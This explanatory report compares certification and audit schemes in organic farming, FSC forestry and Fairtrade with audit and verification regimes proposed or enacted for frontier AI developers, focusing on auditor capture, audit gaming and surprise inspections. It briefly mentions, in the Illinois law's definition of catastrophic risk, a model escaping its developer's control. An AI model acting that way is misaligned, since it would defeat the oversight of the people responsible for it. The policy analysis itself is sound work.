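# Whether renewable certification of frontier AI developers would resist auditor capture and gaming

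## How does renewable certification work in organic food, forestry and fair trade?

Certification vouches for something that a buyer cannot check. A body separate from the seller examines a farm, forest or company against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. A renewable certificate expires after a set time unless its holder qualifies again, though people often use "renewable" for any certificate that depends on repeated checks. Organic food, forestry and fair trade have relied on such arrangements for decades. Several laws and proposals would now have private auditors check frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some would attach a certificate that can lapse. Companies under audit usually want to pass whatever their conduct, a problem that the older schemes have long dealt with and that AI auditors would also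 face.

### The parties to a certificate

A shopper cannot tell whether a coffee grower used a banned pesticide or underpaid the pickers. The grower knows but has a reason to keep quiet. Certification brings in other organisations. One writes the standard, a list of requirements that an outsider can check. The producer applies to a certifier (also called a "certification body" or "certifying agent"), which sends an auditor, compares the findings with the standard, and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditor, which may be a government office or a specialised body, approves and supervises the certifiers.

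In American organic farming, the government takes two of these roles. Congress authorised the programme in 1990 and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). USDA writes the rules, with advice from a board of 15 volunteers from the organic community, and accredits the certifiers, which can be private firms or public agencies. In January 2025 the programme covered 47,566 certified operations.

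The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is an international membership organisation whose certificates cover more than 150 million hectares, according to FSC's *Standards Transparency*. It writes one set of standards for managing forests and another for companies that process and trade the wood. Assurance Services International (ASI), which FSC describes as an independent third party, oversees the certifiers. Fairtrade has a simpler structure. Fairtrade International writes the standards and the auditing requirements, and FLOCERT is the only certifier.

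### From application to renewal

Under the procedures in FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance* (2026), a coffee growers' cooperative that wants to sell on Fairtrade terms fills in a questionnaire, pays a non-refundable application fee, signs a contract and completes an online course. FLOCERT then carries out an initial audit, which always includes a visit. The auditor walks the fields and processing sites, reads the accounts, cross-checks a number of contracts and invoices, and interviews members and workers without the board or management present. At a closing meeting, the auditor presents the non-conformities (recorded failures to meet a requirement), and the cooperative proposes corrective measures. The auditor may explain what a requirement means but may not advise the cooperative on how to meet it.

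After the audit, an evaluator reviews the report and can confirm, change or delete each non-conformity. The evaluator then judges the proposed measures and asks for evidence that the cooperative has carried them out. Under certain conditions the auditor may also act as evaluator, but a colleague who had no earlier part in the case makes the final decision. FLOCERT's deadlines for these steps add up to roughly nine and a half months after the audit, including four months for the cooperative to send in its evidence.

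A successful initial audit opens a three-year cycle. During the cycle, FLOCERT may carry out up to two surveillance audits, which are narrower checks on a certificate already in force, and some of these may be unannounced. The renewal audit comes in the third year and covers every requirement that applies at that point. The cooperative must show full compliance, including the corrections it promised, before FLOCERT issues the next certificate. The certificate is valid for four years, a year longer than the cycle, presumably to leave time for the follow-up.

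A cooperative that does not correct its failures faces suspension or decertification. Suspension is temporary, and existing contracts remain valid. The cooperative may also sign new contracts with certified partners it has traded with in the past year, normally for up to half of the previous year's volume with each. Decertification, which other schemes call withdrawal or revocation, immediately ends all trade on Fairtrade terms, even under existing contracts.

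The consequences of a non-conformity depend on how serious the auditor judges it to be. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) defines a minor non-conformity as a temporary or unusual lapse with limited effects. A major one is, or will probably lead to, a "fundamental failure" to achieve the purpose of the requirement. No formula fixes where a lapse becomes a fundamental failure, so auditors have real discretion. The forest manager must correct a major non-conformity and its cause before the certifier decides on the certificate. For a minor one, the manager must correct the fault but may leave its cause until the next surveillance audit. If the manager misses a deadline, the certifier must refuse the certificate at an initial or renewal audit, or suspend it after a surveillance audit. A suspension can last up to twelve months, or eighteen in exceptional cases, after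 which the certifier must withdraw the certificate.

An American organic farm goes through similar steps to obtain its first certificate. *Subpart E—Certification*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the farm to submit a production plan and name any certifier it has applied to before, with the outcome. The certifier reviews the application, inspects the farm and then decides whether to certify it. The later steps differ, as the last two rows of the table show.

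| | USDA organic | FSC | Fairtrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | USDA, with an advisory board | FSC | Fairtrade International |
| Who certifies | Nearly 80 accredited certifiers, private and public | Certifiers under ASI's oversight | FLOCERT |
| Who pays | The certified farm or company | The certified forest manager or company | The certified producer or trader |
| How long a certificate lasts | No end date; stands until surrender, suspension or revocation | Up to five years | Four years for producers, six for traders, seven for small licensees |
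| What renewal requires | No renewal; a fee, an update and an inspection every year | A new evaluation and a positive decision, with all non-conformities closed | A renewal audit and proof of full compliance |

Small licensees are small businesses licensed to put the Fairtrade mark on their products. In all three schemes, the audited party pays for the audit.

### What an expiry date changes

An organic farm must pay its fee, report changes to its plan and admit an inspector at least once per calendar year. If it fails to do any of these, its certificate remains valid until someone ends it through the steps in eCFR's *Noncompliance procedure for certified operations*. The certifier first sends a written notice that describes each breach, gives the facts behind it and sets a date by which the farm must correct or rebut it. If the farm does neither, the certifier sends a second notice proposing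 suspension or revocation, with reasons. The farm may then request mediation or file an appeal, and the certifier may not suspend or revoke the certificate until that process ends. If the certifier has reason to believe that the farm broke the rules wilfully, it can skip the first notice, but the farm can still contest the proposal. Once a revocation is final, the farm normally cannot be certified again for five years.

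An FSC certificate expires unless the holder undergoes a new evaluation and receives a new decision in its favour. The certifier can extend the term once, by up to six months, but only for reasons beyond both its own control and the holder's. FSC expressly excludes problems in scheduling the audit.

The difference between open-ended and fixed-term certificates matters most when a case is slow or disputed. Suppose a holder contests a finding and the argument lasts a year. An organic farm can keep selling under the label throughout, but a forest manager whose five-year certificate expires during the dispute, with no extension left, cannot. Delay helps the holder of an open-ended certificate because the certifier must establish a breach, whereas it hurts the holder of a fixed-term certificate, who must establish compliance.

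The contrast is incomplete, because contracts can also shift the burden of proof between renewals. FSC certificate holders agree that the certifier may suspend them immediately if, in its "sole opinion", they do not conform. FLOCERT can sanction a cooperative for inadequate evidence of compliance, so the cooperative can lose its standing without anyone showing that it did wrong. An expiry date also leaves the decision with the same certifier, which can sign a renewal as easily as it can overlook a fault if it is determined to keep a client. But if a certifier fails to act because it is short of staff or nervous about an appeal, an FSC certificate runs out on its expiry date, whereas an organic certificate stays in force.

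Organic regulators have argued about expiry dates for twenty years, mostly for a different reason. The National Organic Standards Board, which advises USDA, voted 13 to 1 for them in *Expiration Dates on Certificates of Organic Operation* (2006) because a buyer holding a certificate could not tell whether the supplier was still certified. The board's draft added an expiry date to the certificate but kept the clause under which certification continues until someone ends it, so it is unclear how far the board meant to shift the burden of proof.

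USDA later proposed a weaker version, with expiry dates only on the supplementary sheets that some certifiers attach to certificates. The Organic Trade Association opposed a certificate expiry date, and other commenters warned of confusion and extra work for certifiers. USDA dropped the idea in the final rule (Federal Register, 2023) and stated that "organic certification does not expire". It directed buyers to its public online register, which records suspensions, revocations and surrenders. In *Organic Certificates* (2024), USDA told certifiers that certificates cannot include expiry dates and should instead show an "anniversary date", the day the farm's yearly update is due.

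Some buyers apparently still mistake the printed date for an expiry date. The certifier Kiwa BCS has had to remind its clients that it is not one, and offers a letter of good standing to those whose business partners worry about a date in the past. A good register solves the board's original problem, since anyone can look up a supplier's current status. But it does not shift the burden of proof, so a farm that no longer meets the standard remains listed as certified until a certifier or an official completes the procedure against it.

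The schemes also differ when a certifier loses its approval. FSC certificate holders have six months to move to another certifier, after which, as FSC's *Interpretations of the Normative Framework* (2026) confirms, the old certifier must terminate their certification. Restaurant Business reported that when USDA revoked a Wisconsin certifier's accreditation, officials told its clients to find a replacement as soon as possible, but the clients stayed certified until they surrendered their certification or had it suspended or revoked. USDA does set end dates for certifiers. It lists one in Fairfield, Iowa, as accredited from April 2022 to April 2027 (USDA, 2026), although the organic certificates that firm issues have no end date.

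### Auditor capture and gaming

Auditor capture is one of two kinds of failure that can leave a certificate with a company that does not deserve it. It means that an auditor's judgement favours the interests of the company being audited. For example, an auditor might find that a large forestry company has been logging inside a protected strip along a river for two seasons. The logging is systematic and long-running, both of which point to a major non-conformity under FSC's grading. But the company is the certifier's biggest client in the country and could transfer to a competitor, so the auditor grades the breach as minor. This can happen without a bribe, and the auditor may sincerely believe that the milder grade is fair.

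FSC rules limit personal ties between a certifier's staff and its clients. A certifier with more than twenty forest certificate holders in a country may not send the same auditor to any one of them for more than three consecutive audits. Anyone who has worked for or advised a company may not take part in the certification decision on it for at least three years afterwards. These rules do not remove the certifier's own interest in keeping a paying client, which remains when the auditor changes.

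A company games an audit when it passes without the conduct or safety that the audit is meant to show. Fairtrade auditors normally agree the date of a visit with the cooperative or company and send a letter at least two weeks ahead describing what the audit will cover. The compliance checklist is available online. A flower farm could use those two weeks to hand out gloves and masks, hide prohibited pesticides, and tell its supervisors to send everyone home on time. The auditor's report would then accurately describe an unusual week. FLOCERT says the purpose of its unannounced audits is to let an auditor see what happens on a "typical" day.

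The two failures call for different remedies. More surprise visits make staging harder but achieve little if the auditor does not want to find problems. An auditor with no stake in the result may still see only what the company has prepared. Judging the three schemes therefore requires answering five questions. How often do auditors visit, and with how much warning? Do auditors report what they find when the audited company chooses and pays them? Do certifiers compete for clients on quality or on leniency? How often do they suspend or revoke certificates, and does a low figure mean that holders behave well or that nobody is looking hard? Do certified producers treat land and workers better than uncertified ones? Certificates may go mainly to producers who already met the standard, in which case even audits free of both failures would do little to improve that treatment.

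## What certification or yearly audit of frontier AI developers is proposed or required?

Illinois is the first American state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Developers that pass will not receive a certificate. The consequences for a company that fails are quite different under an audit, a certification scheme and a licensing scheme, though people often use the three terms interchangeably in discussions of AI.

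An audit requirement obliges a company to let an outsider examine it and write a report. The company complies by undergoing the audit, even if the report is damning, and the consequences depend on how regulators, customers or the public respond. A certificate shows that a company has passed an assessment and gives it a benefit. A certified farm may label its food organic, for example, and a certified AI developer might gain protection in a lawsuit. A company without the certificate can keep operating but doesn't get the benefit. A licence is permission to operate, so a company that loses it must stop.

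Neither the Illinois law nor the main federal bill on frontier AI would create a certificate like organic, FSC or Fairtrade approval for developers, or require them to pass a safety review to stay in business.

### Illinois: a yearly audit and a published report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The first audits are due from January 1, 2028. A company that first passed $500 million during 2029 would qualify at the start of 2030 and become subject to the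 audit requirement 90 days later.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own "frontier AI framework", a published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it handles risks from using its models internally.

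The Act lets the developer decide what those commitments contain. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous virology knowledge. The auditor must check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result, but does not have to judge whether 60% is a sensible limit. If the limit becomes inconvenient, the company can raise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In forest certification, FSC writes the standard, so a forest manager cannot change it.

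The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The developer can still replace the auditor the following year, though the Act does not require rotation. The State does not approve or supervise auditors, so Illinois has no equivalent of USDA or ASI, which oversee the certifiers in organic farming and forestry.

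Developers must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on company premises. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the audit's methods. An auditor that finds deviations must also recommend improvements, whereas FLOCERT forbids its auditors to advise on how to meet a requirement. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, but the Act doesn't provide for a certificate beyond this.

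Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. It may remove trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act's audit provisions entitle them only to a redacted version, so ordinarily only the auditor and the developer would see the whole report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the State's possession from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

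Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the audit and framework rules, and doing so requires a civil suit. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and $3 million for each later one. Grounds for a penalty include failing to have the audit done and, in an earlier Illinois General Assembly text of the bill, failing to comply with the company's own framework. A bad audit report does not trigger a fine by itself, though it would presumably help the attorney general prove a violation in court.

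SB 315 therefore requires audits but does not create a revocable certificate. Developers renew only a disclosure statement, which they must file with a fee every year from 2027 before they may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact details, so even a disastrous safety record would not prevent renewal. Under the earlier Illinois General Assembly text, the emergency management agency can itself fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

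California and New York already have transparency laws similar to Illinois's. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. On either account, only Illinois requires an audit every year.

### The FRONTIER Act: licences for the auditors

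The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a stricter kind of review for the biggest companies. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan had recorded no further action by September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

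The bill has two tiers of developer, based on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, it must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with its own framework. The terms of the audit largely copy those in Illinois. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must have the same yearly audit and also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

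The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, so a company cannot pass merely by keeping weak promises. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone build a pathogen. Honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions, so an assessor that wanted to please its client could easily justify a favorable one. FSC auditors also use discretion when they separate major from minor non-conformities, but they start from a much more detailed standard.

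The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the final text before officials see it, although nothing prevents informal discussion earlier. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has a week after that to judge whether the response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an IVO's findings or follow up a serious incident.

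Officials would also see more than those in Illinois. They could obtain the IVO's unredacted report and its supporting materials on request and challenge redactions in the public version. The rules for the yearly compliance audit are less clear. One clause gives officials access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

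A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue IVO licences and have 180 days to write the rules for them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Applicants would have to show their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

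Fear of lawsuits would add little to that incentive, because a licensed IVO could not be liable for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The duty to retain an IVO starts only a year after the government has licensed one with capacity to take on work, so the assessments would never begin if no suitable organisation applied.

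The developer itself holds no certificate or safety licence, so it loses nothing automatically if an IVO report is adverse. Under the U.S. House bill, future regulations would determine when a developer must correct a problem. The bill's penalties for very large developers cover procedural failures, such as denying the IVO access or omitting a required response. These penalties can reach $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million over a year, far above the Illinois maximum.

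The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The order would resemble the suspension of a certificate, except that the Secretary would bear the burden of proof.

If the bill passes, it could displace the Illinois audits before they start. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. It also criticises the sponsors for dropping an earlier draft's whistleblower protections while keeping a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Illinois law protects employees who report such dangers.

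CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed the bill, under which OpenAI would probably face the strictest reviews. The company may be confident in its safety work, or it may expect that the reviews will not be onerous. AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" while seeking further improvements, according to Capitol Releases.

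### Certificates that would help in court

Connecticut and California took a different approach, in which developers seek approval to gain a legal benefit. Both drew on the theory of regulatory markets, in which governments set safety goals and private verifiers compete to certify that companies meet them. The fullest comparison is in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which opposes the model and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead.

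Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in spring 2026 that includes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). If a company certified by one of them were sued because its chatbot's advice injured someone, for example, it could use the certificate to help show that it had taken care, but it could still be found liable.

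California's SB 813 would have gone further by letting developers earn a shield from tort liability (liability to people they harm) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has told a state commission to study the independent verification organisation (IVO) model.

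If a certificate barred claims worth billions of dollars, the threat of withdrawing it would be powerful, because the developer would be exposed to all those claims at once. But the developer would also have far more reason to game the audit or press for a lenient one. If the certificate was a mistake, the injured person would bear much of the loss. Connecticut's milder legal benefit lowers those stakes and lets a court examine the basis for the certificate, though fewer companies may apply.

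The essay notes that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO in all these schemes, which it regards as their main flaw.

### How much an audit could establish

Laws that require an audit may not specify how sure the auditor must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Its several dozen contributors come from research institutes, universities and auditing organisations, and most do not necessarily endorse every claim.

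The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What it offers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of company risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
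| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top assurance level matters most for gaming. If Brundage and colleagues are right about what is feasible, an auditor today could follow best practice and still be unable to rule out that the developer had deceived it about something important. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill sets an assurance level. Their access rules seem compatible with AAL-2, but a developer and a compliant auditor could probably agree on a lower level.

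Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover more than catastrophic risk. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, because a dangerous model can cause harm without being sold. They say that most outside assessments currently rely on public information. When a developer grants deeper access, they add, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether the findings are published.

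To keep findings from going out of date, the paper proposes that each conclusion state the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, an auditor might approve a model's safeguards on the assumption that users cannot retrain it. If the developer later offered retraining to its customers, the approval would lapse that day, even if the next audit were ten months away. Automated monitoring would track fast-changing features, and major releases or serious incidents would prompt a new review. Periodic audits would still cover matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

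To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an oversight body that can revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. These are recommendations, and a developer faces no penalty for ignoring them.

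### ISO/IEC 42001: the certificate that companies already hold

AI companies can already obtain a renewable certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had one, and Microsoft has obtained one for some of its Copilot products. The standard covers an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work on AI.

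The certificate follows the usual cycle for management standards. The company hires a certifier, normally one that a national accreditation body has approved. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then returns to check whether staff follow the procedures. A company that passes receives a three-year certificate, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a renewal audit before expiry. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the management system fails seriously. It normally arranges visits in advance, but may come at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a major change or follow up a suspension.

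An auditor looks for evidence that the company has assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigned responsibility for them, chosen suitable controls, audited itself and corrected its mistakes. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities or the risk a company may accept, and it does not require the auditor to test any model. A company could show a sound procedure for deciding whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the auditor could approve that procedure without judging whether the model would. The company also defines the scope of the certificate, which may cover one group of products and leave out unreleased research models.

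Like FSC's, this certificate has a fixed term and a renewal audit, but it gives little direct evidence about catastrophic risk. The schemes that examine that risk more closely mostly produce reports rather than certificates. The table compares the schemes on the features that mattered in organic food, forestry and fair trade.

| Scheme and status | Renewable? | Who selects the auditor | Surprise visits | Sanction for failure |
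|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | New audit every year; no certificate | Developer | No provision | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, through a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit: bill in committee | New audit every year; no certificate | Developer | No provision | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment: same bill | New report at least every six months; no certificate | Developer, from licensed IVOs | No provision, but government can order an extra assessment at any time | None automatic for an adverse report; emergency order if risk is imminent |
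| Connecticut pilot: law enacted in 2026 | Certificate; no term reported | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | None reported | No certificate to use in court |
| California SB 813: failed in 2026 | Certification; no term reported | Typically the developer | None reported | No liability shield |
| Brundage and colleagues: proposal | Findings lapse when their conditions no longer hold | Left open, with terms to prevent shopping for a favourable auditor | Automated monitoring and reviews after major changes | None for developers; auditors could lose accreditation |
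| ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary, in use | Yes, every three years | Company | Possible after complaints, major changes or suspension | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |

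## How often, and with how little warning, must auditors visit?

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act provides for unannounced visits by private auditors, so a developer would usually know when to have its records in order. Organic, forestry and Fairtrade certification also rely mostly on visits that the certificate holder expects. They differ in how far apart those visits can be and in whether there are other visits in between.

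### The rules in organic food, forestry and fair trade

An American organic farm must be inspected once per calendar year. Inspections in early January of one year and late December of the next would satisfy that rule, even though they are almost two years apart. Unannounced visits can fill such gaps. USDA first issued guidance on them in 2012, after its inspector general asked how often certifiers should visit organic milk producers unannounced, and in January 2023 it published a rule requiring a minimum number of these visits.

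Under USDA's *Unannounced Inspections* (2024), each certifier must make surprise visits to at least 5% of the operations it certifies every year, rounding any fraction up. It may pick them at random, by risk or because of a complaint. The inspector normally gives no notice, but may call up to four hours ahead in special cases, such as when a farm has disease controls. A surprise visit can cover just one field or building, but it replaces the yearly inspection only if it covers the whole operation. Certifiers may not keep clients in places where distance, staffing or security prevents surprise visits.

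Inspectors need the farm's explicit permission to enter, and a farm that refuses receives only a notice of non-compliance at first. A farm with something to hide might well choose the notice, since it could presumably correct the breach by admitting an inspector later. FLOCERT, by contrast, treats a refusal for any reason as grounds for immediate suspension.

The European Union allows longer gaps between visits but requires more unannounced ones. *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018) requires every organic operator to be checked at least once a year. The check must include an on-site inspection unless the operator has gone three years without a breach affecting its products' organic status and the inspecting body rates it low-risk. In that case, up to 24 months may pass between on-site inspections. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/279* (2021) requires at least 10% of all official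 controls to be unannounced, and inspecting bodies must carry out 10% more controls than the yearly checks alone would require.

These quotas look stable. The European Parliament approved a revision of the organic rules on November 24, 2026, but the changes mainly concern imports and small shops, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers* (2026). BILL's *Amending certain production, labelling and certification rules*, a legislative tracker's summary, does not list the article on inspections among the proposed amendments. The European Commission's *Roadmap to reduce the burden on organic operators and national administrations* (2025) promised criteria for controls on high-risk products but did not change the percentages.

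The American quota for surprise visits is 5% of farms and companies, whereas the European quota is 10% of all checks. An American certifier with 1,000 clients owes 50 surprise visits a year. A European certifier with as many clients would carry out 1,000 yearly checks and 100 extra ones, and 110 of those 1,100 would have to be a surprise.

FSC relies more on regular visits. *Forest Management & Stump-to-Forest Gate Chain-of-Custody Surveillance Evaluation Report* (2020), from the certifier SCS Global Services, states that all FSC certificates issued by SCS require annual evaluations. Manulife's *FSC Audit Report 2025* (2025), for example, covers forests in New Zealand whose certificate runs from September 2023 to September 2028. The auditors spent eight days in the field in March 2025 for the second of the four surveillance audits listed on the form, and finalised their report in August.

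Under FSC's *Forest Management Evaluations*, the auditor in a surveillance audit follows up earlier non-conformities and complaints, reads the records of harvesting, chemicals and sales, and interviews people affected by the forestry. If an approved national risk assessment rates a requirement low-risk, the auditor need not look for evidence on it unless someone makes a substantiated allegation. The report can then simply state that "no evidence of non-conformity was observed". If the assessment doesn't rate a requirement, the auditor must examine it at least once per certification cycle, which can mean once in five years.

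FSC's surveillance rules require certifiers to take the season into account, but set no quota for surprise visits. An auditor can come while crews are felling trees or collectors are gathering wild plants. An announced visit during the harvest may well reveal more than a surprise visit when nobody is working in the forest.

Fairtrade gives the certificate holder more influence over the date. A FLOCERT auditor contacts the cooperative at least four weeks before the end of the quarter in which the audit is due. If the first date is inconvenient, the auditor must offer two more. If the cooperative declines all three, FLOCERT can impose a date, or the cooperative can ask in writing, with good reasons, to move the audit to another quarter. The preparation letter arrives at least two weeks before the audit.

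FLOCERT, which audits Fairtrade cooperatives, always announces renewal audits in advance. Its rules state that unannounced audits are "always Confirmation Audits, not Certification Audits", so they take place only between the audits that lead to a certificate. They focus on the parts of the standard that matter most for the cooperative being audited. Cooperatives therefore have more time to prepare for the higher-stakes certification audits. An unannounced audit can still lead to suspension if it finds serious failures, but a cooperative may never receive one. FLOCERT decides whether any interim audit is necessary from the cooperative's past compliance, its structure and the Fairtrade Premium it receives, an extra sum that buyers pay to producers. A cooperative with a good record could go from its initial audit to its renewal audit in the third year without another audit.

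| Scheme | Regular visits | Required surprise visits |
|---|---|---|
| USDA organic | Once per calendar year | At least 5% of each certifier's operations a year |
| EU organic | A yearly check; on-site inspections up to 24 months apart for low-risk operators with three clean years | At least 10% of all controls a year |
| FSC | Yearly surveillance audit; full re-evaluation before the certificate expires | No quota in the surveillance rules |
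| Fairtrade, producers | Initial audit, then a renewal audit in the third year; up to two audits in between | None, and never at renewal |
| Fairtrade, traders | Initial audit, then a renewal audit in the fifth year; up to four audits in between, some of them remote | None, and never at renewal |

### The chance of a surprise visit

Suppose an American certifier randomly picks 5% of its clients for surprise visits each year, and every client can be picked again the next year. If this draw were the only reason for a visit, a farm's chance of going five years without one would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. After ten years, about 60% of farms would still never have had a surprise visit.

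Rounding up raises the chance of a visit for clients of small certifiers. For a certifier with eight clients, 5% is 0.4 visits a year, which rounds up to one. Each client then has a 12.5% chance of a visit in a given year and a 49% chance over five years. But that one visit fills the quota. If the certifier does only the minimum and visits a farm in February, all eight clients can expect no more visits under the quota until January, provided they hear about it.

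Under the European quotas, 1,000 operators would receive 110 surprise visits a year. If the visits were assigned at random and no operator was visited twice in a year, each operator would have an 11% chance of a surprise visit in any one year and a 44% chance of at least one over five years.

If an American inspector who sees part of a farm would notice a particular breach half the time, the chance of detection by surprise visit falls to 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. For a farm that gains $20,000 a year by cheating, surprise visits alone would then make cheating unprofitable on average only if the farm expected to lose more than $800,000 when caught. If organic prices are worth $100,000 a year to the farm, the usual five-year ban after revocation costs it $500,000, which is not enough. The yearly inspection also raises the chance of detection, but mainly for breaches that the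 farm cannot clear up or hide beforehand.

### Choosing whom to surprise

Certifiers can improve these odds by sending inspectors where they expect trouble. Suppose a certifier rated 100 of 1,000 farms as high-risk and sent them 40 of the same 50 surprise visits. Each high-risk farm would have a 40% chance of a surprise visit in a year and a 92% chance over five years. The remaining ten visits would cover 900 farms, whose chance would drop to about 1.1% a year, or 5% over five years. Because farms outside the high-risk group would rarely face a surprise visit, the benefit depends on how accurately the certifier rates risk.

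The evidence on whether breaches can be predicted is mixed. *Adequacy of the overall control system*, a chapter from an evaluation of the EU's earlier organic rules, reviews attempts to do so. Dabbert (2011) and Gambelli and colleagues (2012) found that operators with past breaches were more likely to commit new ones. Slight breaches were also linked to farm size, complex operations and keeping pigs or poultry. But both considered certifiers' data too limited for a good risk-based system, and suggested collecting facts such as turnover and debts. Zorn and colleagues (2013) argued that operators who are seriously short of cash will be more tempted to cheat.

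Past breaches are an imperfect guide to risk because records include only those that inspectors found. A farm that hides its breaches from inspectors builds up a clean record and looks safe. In the EU, three years without a recorded breach can qualify it for a longer gap between on-site inspections. Some random visits are therefore worth keeping even if the risk ratings are good, to catch farms with undeserved ratings and to test whether the ratings work. USDA lets certifiers select farms at random or by risk and tells them to plan for visits across their whole client base, including distant farms.

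### What inspection records can and cannot show

Practice has varied widely under the same European rules. The evaluation's figures for 2007 to 2009 come from one certifier or public authority in each of five countries. Danish operators received an average of 1.02 to 1.04 visits a year and Italian operators 1.44 to 1.56, while importers in the Italian sample received about three. In Germany, Zorn and colleagues (2010) found that the unannounced share of visits in 2006 ranged from 5.8% to 19.4% across nine certifiers, so a farm's chance of an unannounced visit depended partly on which certifier it had hired.

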